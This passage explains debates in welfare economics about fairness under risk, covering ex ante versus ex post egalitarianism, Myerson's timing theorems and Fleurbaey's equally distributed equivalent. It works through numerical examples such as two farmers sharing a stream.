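Harsanyi supported the argument with examples, one of which concerns genes. He imagined that genetic engineers could reallocate everybody's genes at random. If random allocation is fair, he argued, Diamond's supporters should prefer this to leaving the genes as nature distributed them, but hardly anyone thinks that it would be an improvement.

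Epstein and Segal agree that it wouldn't be, and deny that Diamond's view implies otherwise. They say society should toss a coin between two options only if it finds them equally good. Before birth, when people have names but no genes, society doesn't mind who gets which genes, although each person minds a great deal. A random allocation is then best, and it happens naturally. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so the options are not equally good and a second draw would make things worse. Because Epstein and Segal take account of a draw that has already happened, they also answer the objection that a fair-minded society would keep tossing the coin forever.

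Their answer works only if the claims are clearly unequal after birth. Epstein and Segal assume that society's preferences are continuous, so if a toss is strictly better than either of two equally good options, it is still better when one option is very slightly worse. So a slight advantage for the people nature has favoured would not rule out a second draw. In their theory, each person's weight after a draw depends on how well they would have fared under the alternative that did not occur, and this makes the claims unequal enough to rule out a second draw.

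Sen had already argued in 1977 that the example counts against Harsanyi at least as much as against Diamond. A utilitarian who looks only at the sum of utilities must be indifferent to the reallocation of genes, since the same numbers go to different people, but most people think it would be wrong. Epstein and Segal add a case in which surgeons can transplant organs without risk or cost. When someone's organ fails, society could leave the patient to bear the loss or wait for a donor, or it could pick a person at random and force them to swap organs with the patient. One person is ill in either case, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Epstein and Segal say that the forced swap is worse, because chance has already decided who is ill.

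I doubt that the earlier lottery explains the reaction in either case.

Most people would object just as strongly if the illness were not random, such as a disease that strikes only one family. A simpler explanation is that people have a right to their own bodies, whereas the drug in Diamond's example belongs to nobody yet. If so, the gene and organ cases provide little evidence for or against the value of lotteries.

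A good or burden that nobody already holds is a better test. Epstein and Segal imagine two people who differ only in eye colour, one green and one blue, and one of them must go to war. If society finds both choices equally good, their axioms favour a draw. An opponent might reply that always sending the green-eyed person is just as random, because nature assigned the eye colours. Epstein and Segal accept this for a society that already has such a rule, since the assignment of eye colours served as the draw and society is no longer indifferent about whom to send. Where no such rule exists, officials should toss a coin. Under their axioms, then, randomness has value whether or not it is artificial.

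This consistency has a drawback, because their theory doesn't specify the time from which chances are assessed, and so doesn't settle which accidents of nature count as a fair draw. Saunders is more definite, and argues that because equal chances serve as a surrogate for equal claims, there can be a reason to favour an artificial lottery over a natural one. The eye-colour rule shows why one might agree, since whoever wrote it knew which people had green eyes, while someone who tosses a coin doesn't know in advance who will win.

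### Which axiom to give up

In the 1975 paper Harsanyi also said that anyone who finds the sum of utilities too inegalitarian should keep the rationality axioms and reject what he called the individualism axiom, which is Pareto indifference. He warned that this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concern for how well people's lives go.

Harsanyi's advice does not help someone who prefers T to S. Indifference between T and S follows without any Pareto principle, so a person who gives up Pareto but keeps independence and anonymity must still be indifferent. The advice suits only an egalitarian who cares about final results and prefers J to T.

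Sen was sympathetic to both kinds. According to Hosoya, Sen considered it a serious defect of Harsanyi's theorem that it excludes Rawls's *maximin* principle, which judges a society by its worst-off members. Maximin ranks T above S when applied to expected utilities, and J above T when applied to final outcomes. Harsanyi's warning about humanitarian concern is aimed at the version applied to final outcomes, because only that version can overrule a judgement that everybody shares about their own prospects.

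## Myerson's example and theorems, 1981

Both people are indifferent between T and J, so a society that insists on J overrules nobody. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, gave a harder case, in which a society that puts equal results first rejects an option that both people prefer. Prettenthaler (2008) reports the numbers in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*. Two people can either have 4 each for certain or toss a fair coin, with the winner getting 10 and the loser nothing.

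Suppose two farmers share a stream. In prospect E, they split the water and each has a utility of 4. In prospect M, they toss a coin and send the whole stream to the winner's farm, so the winner has a utility of 10 and the loser 0.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected minimum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
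| M | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Each farmer's expected utility from the toss is 5. These are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so the 5 already accounts for any dislike of risk, and both farmers prefer M.

### Independence against unanimity

Someone who cares about equal results may well think (4, 4) better than (10, 0), and better than (0, 10) too, although the total is smaller. Independence then settles how they must rank E and M:

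1. Since (4, 4) is better than (10, 0), a toss between (4, 4) and (0, 10) is better than a toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which is M.
2. Since (4, 4) is better than (0, 10), having (4, 4) on both sides of the coin, which is E, is better than a toss between (4, 4) and (0, 10).
3. So E is better than M.

By ex ante Pareto, however, M is better than E, because each farmer expects 5 instead of 4.

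Unlike the three-line derivation for S and T, this one doesn't use anonymity. Someone who counts the first farmer's utility three times as heavily as the second's escapes the conflict, but only because they rate (10, 0) at 30 and (4, 4) at 16, and so don't prefer to split the water in the first place.

Suppose someone who also accepts anonymity ranks (3, 2) above (6, 0). They must then rank (2, 3) above (0, 6), and by independence they must prefer a coin toss between (3, 2) and (2, 3) to one between (6, 0) and (0, 6). But each person expects 2.5 from the first toss and 3 from the second, so this preference violates the Pareto principle. The same argument works for other numbers, so nobody who accepts all three principles can rank a smaller total above a larger one. For two people, this is a short way to derive Harsanyi's equally weighted sum.

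An ex post egalitarian can accept the three steps and conclude that E is better. The expected minimum satisfies independence, and it scores E at 4 and M at 0. So independence is compatible with ex post egalitarianism, but independence and ex ante Pareto together exclude it.

The example is also a problem for some egalitarians who accept Pareto over T and J. Under the sum of square roots, T and J have the same ex post score, but E scores 4 and M about 3.16. The square root makes society more cautious than the farmers themselves. It would do so even for a single farmer, where there is no inequality, since √4 is 2 and an even chance of √10 or 0 is worth about 1.58.

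Someone who rejects only the independence axiom can prefer (4, 4) to (10, 0) and still prefer M to E. The ex ante view, which ranks options by the minimum of expected utilities, gives these preferences. As with the slow coin toss, the drawback is that society knows it will end up with an outcome it ranks below one it could have had for certain. Supporters of M can at least reply that both farmers wanted the toss. But if the farmers could still split the water after the coin had landed, this society would want them to, which would break the promise that made the toss attractive.

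### Deciding before or after the uncertainty resolves

Myerson treated this as a problem about the timing of social choices. The two main conditions in the theorems already appear in the title of Myerson's 1978 discussion paper, *Linearity, Concavity, and Scale Invariance in Social Choice Functions*.

The theorems use *choice functions* rather than rankings of lotteries. A choice function selects one utility pair from every choice problem, which is a set of pairs (or longer lists, if there are more people) that society can choose from. The set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Society can reach those points, as expected utilities, by tossing a fair or biased coin. The set is also *comprehensive*, meaning that society can always waste utility. For example, if (4, 4) is available, so are (4, 3) and (0, 0). The utilitarian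 rule selects the pair with the largest sum or weighted sum, and the egalitarian rule selects the highest pair at which both people have the same utility.

Suppose now that the land slopes, so that only one of the two farms can take the whole stream, and a survey is equally likely to find that it is the first or the second. In problem A, where it is the first, the farmers can choose (4, 4), (10, 0) or a lottery over the two. In problem B, where it is the second, they can choose (4, 4), (0, 10) or a lottery over those.

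Society can wait for the survey and then choose, or it can adopt a plan now that names a choice for each result. The plan "(10, 0) in A and (0, 10) in B" gives each farmer an expected utility of 5. In general, a plan's expected utilities lie halfway between its two choices. The halfway points of all plans form a new choice problem, written ½A + ½B. Its highest equal pair is (5, 5), and no pair in it has a larger sum.

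| | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average of the two | Choice from ½A + ½B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian rule | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Utilitarian rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

Before the survey, an egalitarian society plans to send the whole stream to whichever farm can take it, because this gives both farmers the highest equal expectation. After the survey it splits the water instead. Both farmers would have done better, in expectation, if society had kept to its plan.

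The gap is wider when the farmers can't split the water. One problem then contains (10, 0) and everything below it, and the other contains (0, 10) and everything below it. The egalitarian rule gives (0, 0) in each, because letting either farmer use the stream would put that farmer ahead. But the halfway points between the two problems are (5, 5) and everything below it, so the same rule gives (5, 5) when applied in advance. The utilitarian rule gives (10, 0) and (0, 10), which average to (5, 5), the same point it selects in advance.

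### When timing makes no difference

A choice function is *linear* if, for any problems A and B and any probability α, its choice from αA + (1 − α)B equals α times its choice from A plus (1 − α) times its choice from B. The choice from the mixed problem is what society would plan in advance, and the mixture of the separate choices is what people can expect if society waits until it knows which problem it faces.

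Myerson's first theorem is that every linear choice function that satisfies a Pareto condition is utilitarian. This means that there are nonnegative weights, not all zero, such that the choice in every problem maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. A weak Pareto condition is enough, one that rules out a choice only when another option is better for everyone. Some weights can then be zero, so a rule that always does what is best for the first farmer counts as utilitarian.

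The farmers' example contains the main idea of a proof. Suppose a utilitarian gives the first farmer weight a and the second 1 − a. Then (4, 4) scores 4 and (10, 0) scores 10a, so the utilitarian can split the water in A only if a is at most 0.4. Splitting it in B requires a to be at least 0.6, so no weights justify both choices. A linear rule can't make both choices either, because it would then have to choose (4, 4) from ½A + ½B, where (5, 5) is better for both farmers.

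The general argument mixes all the problems in any finite list. A linear rule's choice from the mixture is the average of its choices from the separate problems, and by the Pareto condition no available point is better for everyone. In a convex set, every such point maximizes some weighted sum. The maximum of that sum over the mixture is the average of its maximums over the separate problems, so if any separate choice fell short of its maximum, the average would fall short too. The rule therefore maximizes the same weighted sum in every problem on the list. A standard compactness argument extends this result from finite lists to all problems.

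Linearity plays the same role here as independence does in Harsanyi's theorem, and Prettenthaler proves a corollary that connects the two conditions. Suppose a ranking of utility pairs obeys independence, and society always chooses a pair that ranks highest. Let p be best in A and q best in B, and let p′ and q′ be any other choices from A and B. By independence, αp + (1 − α)q is at least as good as αp′ + (1 − α)q, which is at least as good as αp′ + (1 − α)q′. The best plan is therefore to make the best choice in each problem, as linearity requires. The ranking in the corollary comes from a 1994 theorem by Philippe Mongin, who extended Harsanyi's result to rules that rank lotteries for every possible combination of individual utilities.

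Ex ante Pareto is also implicit in the framework, because the points in a choice problem are expected utilities. T and J are therefore the same point, and nobody can choose one over the other. This excludes ex post egalitarians even without linearity, and linearity then excludes ex ante egalitarians.

### Ties

Every linear rule that satisfies the Pareto condition is utilitarian, but some utilitarian rules are not linear, because the way they break ties can depend on whether the choice is made before or after the problem is known. Suppose the farmers can divide 10 units of utility however they like in one problem, but only between (10, 0) and (8, 2) in another. Every division has the same sum, so a utilitarian who breaks ties by choosing the most equal pair selects (5, 5) in the first problem and (8, 2) in the second, which average (6.5, 3.5). If the two problems are equally likely and the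 utilitarian chooses a plan before knowing which will arise, the expected utilities available run from (10, 0) to (4, 6), and the same tie-breaking rule selects (5, 5).

*Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (Bachi and Rachmilevitch, 2022) shows that, for two people, the linear rules that satisfy weak Pareto are the utilitarian ones with "egalitarian tie-breaking". The example shows that this cannot mean choosing the most equal levels of utility. Taking the midpoint of the tied pairs does work. It gives (5, 5) and (9, 1), which average (7, 3), the midpoint of the tied plans. The midpoint gives both farmers the same gain over their own worst tied results, however well off they already are. "Egalitarian" must have a broad sense, since a rule that divided every tied stretch in some other fixed proportion would also be linear.

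In Diamond's case, every pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) ties, and the midpoint is the fair coin toss. A utilitarian with this tie-breaking rule would toss the coin but wouldn't think it better than giving the drug to the first person. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, accepts coin tosses as a secondary rule that applies only when the main principles leave a tie.

### When everyone prefers to plan ahead

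Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition. A choice function is *concave* if planning ahead leaves everyone at least as well off, in expectation, as waiting. The egalitarian rule is concave. If it gives equal pairs in A and B, the mixture of those pairs is also equal and available in advance, so the pair it chooses in advance is at least as high. Timing still affects the result, but Myerson wrote, in a passage Prettenthaler quotes, that it "would never be a cause for dispute", because everyone would want society to decide early.

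The theorem also assumes weak Pareto and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that removing options society would not have chosen does not change its choice. Every choice function that meets these conditions is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

The simplest problems, which contain a single pair and everything below it, help to explain why only two kinds of rule are left. Suppose that a rule always chooses that pair in such a problem. Mixing another problem with one of these only rescales and shifts the other problem, and by concavity the rule's choice has to shift by the same amount, apart from complications about ties. How well off people already are therefore doesn't affect the choice, so the rule cannot favour the worse off, and it maximises a weighted sum.

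Suppose that the rule sometimes wastes something, as the egalitarian rule does when it gives (0, 0) although (10, 0) is available. It accepts some pairs in full, such as (4, 4), and by concavity it must also accept in full any pair halfway between two of these. For the egalitarian rule, the accepted pairs form a straight line. A compromise rule might accept a band of pairs around that line by maximising the sum of utilities subject to a gap of at most 1 between the farmers. In problem A this rule gives (4.6, 3.6). Suppose A now arises with only an even chance, and otherwise both farmers get nothing. If society waits, the farmers can expect (2.3, 1.8). But halving the utilities also halves the gaps, so a society that plans ahead can favour the first farmer more, and it chooses (2.6, 1.6). The second farmer expects less when society plans ahead, so the rule is not concave.

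"Egalitarian" has a broad meaning in this theorem, because a rule that always gave the first farmer twice as much as the second would meet the same conditions. Anonymity excludes such rules and leaves only the line of exact equality.

The rule that the theorem leaves egalitarians is wasteful. Most would prefer a gentler rule that first does as much as possible for the worst-off person, then as much as possible for the other person without making the worst-off person any worse off. Suppose the farmers are equally likely to face problem B or a problem in which the whole stream can go to the first farm and splitting it is impossible. The gentler rule gives (4, 4) in B and (10, 0) in the other problem, so the farmers can expect (7, 2) if society waits to see which problem arises. If society plans ahead, the rule gives (5, 5). The first farmer would rather wait and the second would rather plan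 ahead, so they disagree about timing. Under the wasteful rule both farmers want to plan ahead, but only because waiting could leave the first farmer with nothing from a stream that nobody else can use.

### Bargaining and arbitration

The weights in the linearity theorem are the same in every problem, which makes sense only if people's utility scales have comparable units. Bargaining theorists usually assume that the units aren't comparable. John Nash derived his bargaining rule, which maximises the product of people's gains, from four conditions, one of which is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, replaced that condition with a weakened form of linearity and obtained *relative utilitarianism*, which divides each person's gain by the most that person could gain in the problem at hand and maximises the sum of the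 results.

The farmers' example shows that linearity had to be weakened. In problem A the first farmer could gain at most 10 and the second at most 4, so (4, 4) scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and (10, 0) scores 1. Relative utilitarians therefore split the water in A, and for the same reason in B. If they plan ahead, each farmer could expect at most 7, so (5, 5) scores 10/7 and (4, 4) only 8/7. They then choose (5, 5), so the timing effect returns in a rule that is supposed to be utilitarian. The theorem's conclusion about egalitarians thus relies on comparable units, which egalitarians themselves need.

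Peitler reaches relative utilitarianism by a different condition, which is close to independence. If society would choose an option when it cannot use lotteries, that option must still be among its best choices when it can. An egalitarian choosing among (4, 4), (10, 0) and (0, 10) without lotteries takes (4, 4). With lotteries, a coin toss between the other two options gives (5, 5), which is better for both people, so no rule that satisfies Pareto can still choose (4, 4). Nash's rule violates the condition too, because the product of utilities is largest at (4, 4) among the three options but larger still at (5, 5). Peitler also shows that if the units of utility have meaning, a version of the same conditions leads to the plain sum of utilities.

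Peitler's main application is arbitration, where a neutral person settles a dispute outside court. The American Arbitration Association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases. Myerson's example suggests why companies might want this. Many companies agree to arbitration in a contract, before they know what they will quarrel about. If each expects to have the stronger case half the time, and splitting the difference destroys some of the value, both should prefer an arbitrator who picks a winner. Once a dispute begins, the company with the weaker case would rather split the difference.

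### A plan for disaster relief

Prettenthaler gives an example in which the same conflict over timing affects public policy. A society of two people faces a 5% chance of a disaster, such as a flood. It first chooses between two insurance programmes. Once it knows whether the disaster has happened, it decides whether to equalise incomes at a utility of 500 each. Unless society equalises, the better programme gives the two people utilities of (500, 1,000) without a disaster and (1,000, 400) with one. The two plans that matter most are to never equalise and to equalise only after a disaster.

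| | No disaster (95%) | Disaster (5%) | Expected utilities | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected minimum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never equalise | (500, 1,000) | (1,000, 400) | (525, 970) | 525 | 495 | 1,495 |
| Equalise after a disaster | (500, 1,000) | (500, 500) | (500, 975) | 500 | 500 | 1,475 |

An ex ante egalitarian who maximises the minimum of expected utilities plans never to equalise, because the first person has the worse prospects and getting 1,000 in a flood improves them. But if the flood happens, the second person is worse off, with 400, and the same egalitarian now wants to equalise. "Help the worst off" has two meanings because the person with the worst prospects is not the one who suffers most in the flood.

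Prettenthaler warns against concluding that egalitarians cannot be dynamically consistent. Someone who ranks plans by the expected minimum decides at the start to equalise after a disaster, and then does so. The utilitarian is also consistent, and never equalises. The utilitarian formula is also linear, meaning that it makes no difference whether it is applied to expected utilities or to final ones. Linearity is therefore a stronger condition than dynamic consistency, and an ex post egalitarian can be dynamically consistent without it.

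The disaster example uses numbers that help the utilitarian's case more than necessary. Equalising after the disaster takes 500 from the first person to give the second 100, and only an egalitarian as strict as one who looks solely at the worse-off person would insist on it. The milder Gini formula, (3 × lower + higher)/4, scores (1,000, 400) at 550 and (500, 500) at 500, so someone using it would keep the original plan. It does lead to a reversal in the farmers' case, where it scores (10, 0) at 2.5 and (4, 4) at 4. The disaster example also lacks the unanimity of Myerson's. The first person expects 25 more without relief and the second expects 5 more with it, so Pareto does not rank the two plans.

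Prettenthaler concludes that a society that gives priority to the worst-off victims must abandon the independence axiom. That is too strong, because the expected minimum is a counterexample. Prettenthaler also concludes that such a society cannot let people take whatever risks they prefer, which is right if the society judges by final results. Voluntary insurance won't guarantee enough for the worst-off victims, and people who expect relief have less reason to buy it, so the society has to overrule some of their choices about risk. Finally, Prettenthaler doubts that any true egalitarian would find M equitable, since it always leaves somebody with nothing. An ex ante egalitarian does, so the doubt presupposes that equality is about final results. Someone who holds that view and keeps independence has to explain why society should refuse the farmers a coin toss that both of them want.

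## Ex post egalitarianism without ex ante Pareto, from 1981

The economist Peter Hammond was an early defender of the view that society should judge by final results, even when everyone would rather take a risk. Diamond had mentioned this approach as an interesting alternative in a footnote to another 1967 paper, on the stock market, and Hammond's supervisor, James Mirrlees, passed the idea on to him. Hammond developed it in papers of 1981 and 1983.

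In Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond recalls wanting incomes to be as equal as possible and seeing that this aim conflicts with free trade in risks. Suppose two people have incomes of 100 each. One thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, the other a 60% chance of dry weather, and they bet 50 on it. Each expects to gain 10, so the bet is an ex ante Pareto improvement if both care only about expected income. But whatever the weather, one of them will have 150 and the other 50, so an egalitarian who approves the bet today will want to reverse it tomorrow.

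This inconsistency made Hammond uneasy. In 1980, while travelling to a conference in Caen, he realised that his earlier argument about consistent planning would imply the independence axiom if the plans included chance events. He rewrote his conference paper to argue that a dynamically consistent society must judge by final results.

The argument requires society to apply the same standard before and after the weather is known, but it doesn't determine what the standard should be, and a utilitarian is just as consistent. Hammond's own proposal was utilitarian in form. Society maximises the expected sum of numbers that measure how good each person's result is ethically, so the numbers can include a concern for distribution. People's own attitudes to risk count only if society judges them ethically appropriate. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) objects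 that this leaves open how much priority the worse off should get and how far society may override people's preferences.

One simple way to settle both questions is *expected prioritarianism*, which takes the square root (or another concave function) of each person's utility, adds the results, and ranks prospects by the expected sum. It obeys independence, and it ranks splitting the farmers' water above tossing a coin for it.

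### Public safety and the law

Legal scholars took up the question in the 2000s. In 2005 Alon Harel, Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal showed that judging by final results can lead to different recommendations about criminal law than utilitarianism does. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, extended the approach to many other legal questions, including security against terrorism and the taxation of capital gains. They assume *welfarism*, the principle that only people's wellbeing should matter in social choices, and conclude that a welfarist who cares about equality should judge by final results. They call this conclusion counterintuitive because they also prove that every such approach must sometimes reject an option that gives everyone better prospects.

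Safety regulation is a practical example. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 100. A hazard, such as a contaminated batch of food, will kill exactly one of them, reducing that person's utility to 0, but nobody knows who it will be. A regulator can remove the hazard at a cost that everyone shares equally.

- If the hazard remains, each person has a 1% chance of losing 100, so everyone's expected utility is 99. Each person would give up at most 1 to remove it.
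- If the hazard remains, the square roots add up to 990, because 99 people contribute 10 each and the victim contributes nothing. The sum would also be 990 if everyone had 98.01 for certain. An expected prioritarian would therefore make everyone give up as much as 1.99.

If removing the hazard costs 1.5, everyone would rather keep the risk, but an expected prioritarian would remove it anyway. Even with one victim among a million people, the most a prioritarian would spend is almost exactly twice what people would choose to pay. Mongin and Pivato report, from Adler and Sanchirico's work, that the ex post approach typically leads to more spending on preventing risks such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which threaten everybody slightly and harm a few people very badly.

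The regulator can point out that the 100 people agree only because none of them knows who will die. Once the victim is known, 99 people are glad to have kept the 1.5, and one would have given up far more to be alive. But the victim also preferred to take the risk, given the best evidence available, and would have had no complaint against a regulator who respected that choice. The main question is whether a choice made in ignorance should bind the person who loses by it.

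*Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism*, a reply to Adler and Sanchirico, describes their policymaker as considering both expected equality and the total, so not every gain in equality justifies a loss in the total. In the example, the regulator would not remove the hazard if doing so cost 3 each.

People's insurance choices raise the same problem. Suppose a given sum of money does twice as much for a healthy person as for a sick one. Fleurbaey points out that people would then use an insurance market to have more money when healthy and less when sick. Everyone wants this insurance, even though it widens the gap between the lucky and the unlucky. A society that judges by final results may want to move money from the healthy to the sick instead.

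The two approaches also recommend different amounts of saving. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, find under standard assumptions that a prioritarian who judges by expected utilities always consumes more today than a utilitarian, and so saves less for the risky future. A prioritarian who judges by final results usually consumes less today than a utilitarian.

### The equally distributed equivalent

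An expected prioritarian overrules people even when equality isn't at stake. Suppose both farmers could take a gamble that gives each of them 9 on heads and nothing on tails. Each expects 4.5, and they always end up with equal amounts. But the expected sum of square roots is 3, while splitting the water for certain scores 4, so an expected prioritarian forbids the gamble. Fleurbaey regards this as a serious fault and asks whether a criterion can give weight to final inequality without this fault.

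Fleurbaey's answer is to rank prospects by the expected value of the *equally distributed equivalent* of their outcomes, a concept from the measurement of inequality. It is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual outcome. If society ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of the square roots of utilities, then (10, 0) is as good as (2.5, 2.5), because √10 = √2.5 + √2.5. For two people with utilities a and b, the equally distributed equivalent is ((√a + √b)/2)². It is 0.25 for the outcome (1, 0), and for an equal outcome it is the utility each person has.

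| | Heads | Tails | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| J | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| M | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| Shared gamble | (9, 9) | (0, 0) | 3 | 4.5 |

The two criteria rank all certain outcomes the same way, because halving and squaring a sum of roots doesn't change which of two sums is larger. They can rank risky prospects differently, because squaring changes the relative sizes of the differences between the outcomes' values. Like expected prioritarianism, Fleurbaey's criterion rejects M, but it allows the shared gamble and ranks J above T.

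The criterion follows from three axioms:

- *Dominance*: if one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the prospect is at least as good. (A version that requires the outcome to be better in every state, and concludes that the prospect is better, would also do.)
- *Pareto for no risk*: if everyone has more in one certain outcome than in another, it is better.
- *Pareto for equal risk*: if two prospects never produce any inequality, and everyone's expected utility is higher under one of them, that one is better.

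Fleurbaey proves that under these axioms a prospect with a higher expected equally distributed equivalent is always better. To see why, replace each outcome of M by its equivalent, (2.5, 2.5). The old and new outcomes are equally good in each state, so by dominance the new prospect is as good as M. It contains no inequality, so Pareto for equal risk can compare it with E, where everyone has 4, and E is better. The same method turns T into 0.25 each for certain and leaves J alone, because both outcomes of J are already equal. Everyone expects 0.5 from J, so J is better. (If society's ranking has jumps, an outcome may have no exact equivalent, and the proof then adds or subtracts a tiny amount.)

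The theorem doesn't assume independence, but independence follows if society's ranking is continuous. Dominance, which is much weaker than independence, lets us replace each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility. Society then ranks these equal risks by expected utility because individuals do. The axioms don't require a concern for equality either. Utilitarianism satisfies them all, with average utility as the equally distributed equivalent. Egalitarians can use the theorem to extend their judgements about riskless outcomes to risky ones.

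Fleurbaey supports dominance with an example. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt those in the tropics, or do the reverse, and that the resulting distribution would be much worse either way. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, although it is certain to do harm by the egalitarian's own standards.

A less comfortable implication of the criterion is that a society using it will spend most on preventing a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of two people and least on one that may kill both. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let each person face an even chance of death. The prospect T, in which exactly one person dies, scores 0.25. Independent risks score 0.375. The prospect J, in which both die or both survive, scores 0.5. Many people have the opposite fear, of losing everybody at once. Fleurbaey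 thinks this fear makes sense only when a catastrophe would also threaten later generations, and these belong in the calculation anyway. When the two people are all there are, J is the hazard most likely to kill nobody, with a chance of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent risks and 0 for T.

### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey's axioms apply the Pareto principle to risk only when everyone is in the same position, so they don't require us to follow the farmers' preference for M. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, defends this by imagining an egalitarian evaluator who knows everything, including how the coin will land. If it will land on heads, she compares (4, 4) with (10, 0), and if it will land on tails, she compares (4, 4) with (0, 10). She chooses (4, 4) in both cases, so Fleurbaey concludes that we should choose it too, even though we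 don't know how the coin will land. In 2013 Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve developed this into a general argument against ex ante Pareto, on the principle that we should decide as we would with full information.

The argument also gives a reason to discount the farmers' agreement. Each farmer wants the toss only because neither knows who will win. If they knew, the winner would want the toss and the loser would want to split the water. Economists usually give informed preferences priority over uninformed ones, and Fleurbaey says that a society choosing E sides with the informed preference of the person who would be worse off.

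None of this forbids a person to gamble alone. If someone can either keep 4 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or nothing, they would accept the toss on heads and refuse it on tails if fully informed. Because the right choice depends on the result, they have to weigh the chances. A fully informed society would make the same choice about M whichever farmer won, because it doesn't care which one wins. People are usually overruled on the grounds that they have made a mistake, but on this defence the farmers' preference and society's opposite preference are both reasonable.

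The argument is a weaker defence of equality than it appears, because a fully informed utilitarian prefers (10, 0) to (4, 4) on heads and (0, 10) to (4, 4) on tails, and so recommends M. Full information supports dominance, but dominance favours E only for someone who already prefers (4, 4) to the unequal outcomes.

Critics also question whether there is a final result to be informed about. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that what counts as a result in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. Suppose the farmers split the water, but "4 each" is only an average, because a blight will later strike one of the two farms, chosen by chance. The real outcomes are then (8, 0) and (0, 8). Under the square-root criterion, each of these is as good as 2 for each farmer, so E now scores 2 and M, at 2.5, becomes the better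 choice. A more detailed description of M could reverse the ranking again. The farmers' expected utilities stay the same throughout, so the ex ante ranking does not change.

An ex post egalitarian can reply that the ranking should use the most detailed description of outcomes, which includes how each person's whole life turns out. This answers the objection in principle, provided such a description exists. But it doesn't help the regulator, who has to use a less detailed description and whose verdict may depend on which one. The problem is least serious when the remaining uncertainty would affect everyone alike.

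A further difficulty is that, if the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact before the toss about who will win, and then the farmers are not ignorant of anything. Fleurbaey notes that anyone who believes in such a world would object to the word "ignorance", but replies that someone who knows the final state still knows more, so the farmers are ignorant by comparison. He also holds that most risks in practice come from ignorance of the relevant facts.

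### People whom a risk does not touch

The full-information argument does not settle the choice when the best option depends on how the coin lands. Suppose Ann and Bob have 2 each, and Ann can exchange her 2 for a gamble that gives her 4.01 on heads and 0.01 on tails. Her expected payoff is 2.01, so she prefers the gamble, and Bob has 2 either way. Yet the square-root version of Fleurbaey's criterion ranks the gamble lower, scoring it at about 1.75 against 2 for the status quo.

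Pareto for equal risk doesn't apply, since Ann and Bob are not in the same position. Fleurbaey considers a stronger axiom, which says that if some people share a risk equally, and everybody else is unaffected and faces no risk, society should respect the risk-takers' preference. The axiom is hard to reject, and it rules out equality altogether. Compare Ann's gamble with a prospect Z that gives both people 2.99 on heads and 0.99 on tails:

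1. By the stronger axiom, Ann's gamble is better than 2 each for certain.
2. Both people expect only 1.99 from Z, so by Pareto for equal risk, 2 each for certain is better than Z.
3. Ann's gamble is therefore better than Z.

But on heads the choice is between (4.01, 2) and (2.99, 2.99), and on tails it is between (0.01, 2) and (0.99, 0.99). In both states Z removes a gap of about 2 and lowers the total by 0.03. Anyone who thinks this trade worthwhile prefers the outcome of Z in both states, and so by dominance must prefer Z. The loss can be as small as we like, so even a very slight preference for equality leads to the contradiction. Fleurbaey proves in general that dominance and the stronger axiom together imply a weighted sum of utilities. This result is stronger than Harsanyi's because both premises are weaker, and it worries Fleurbaey more than ordinary ex ante Pareto does.

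Expected prioritarians also refuse Ann's gamble, since the average of √4.01 and √0.01 is about 1.05, which is less than √2, about 1.41. But they refuse it because of what might happen to Ann, and would do so even if Bob had 5 or didn't exist. Their criterion is *separable*, meaning that society can judge what happens to some people without knowing how the others fare. Fleurbaey's criterion is not separable. If it takes the minimum as the equally distributed equivalent, it rejects Ann's gamble when Bob has 2, because the worse-off person would still have 2 if Ann won but only 0.01 if she lost. When Bob has 5, Ann is the worse-off person whether she wins or loses, and the criterion allows the gamble.

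This difference explains the disagreement about T and J. Each person has the same chances under both, so only a society that considers the two people's outcomes together can prefer J.

The prioritarian has a strong argument for not doing so. The people who are certain to be unaffected by today's risks include everyone who has already died. If Bob lived in the Bronze Age, it seems absurd that Ann's choices should depend on how well his life went. Leaving out the dead would avoid this, but then the evaluation would change as people die, and a plan that was best at the start might have to be abandoned.

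Fleurbaey replies that comparisons with the dead are less odd than they sound. Under the minimum, for example, people can take any risk that would leave them better off than their ancestors even if they were unlucky. The criterion counts against a risk only when it could leave them worse off than their ancestors, and many people who care about sustainability object to such risks. Leaving out the dead would also rarely cause trouble in practice, because few decisions affect only generations that haven't been born.

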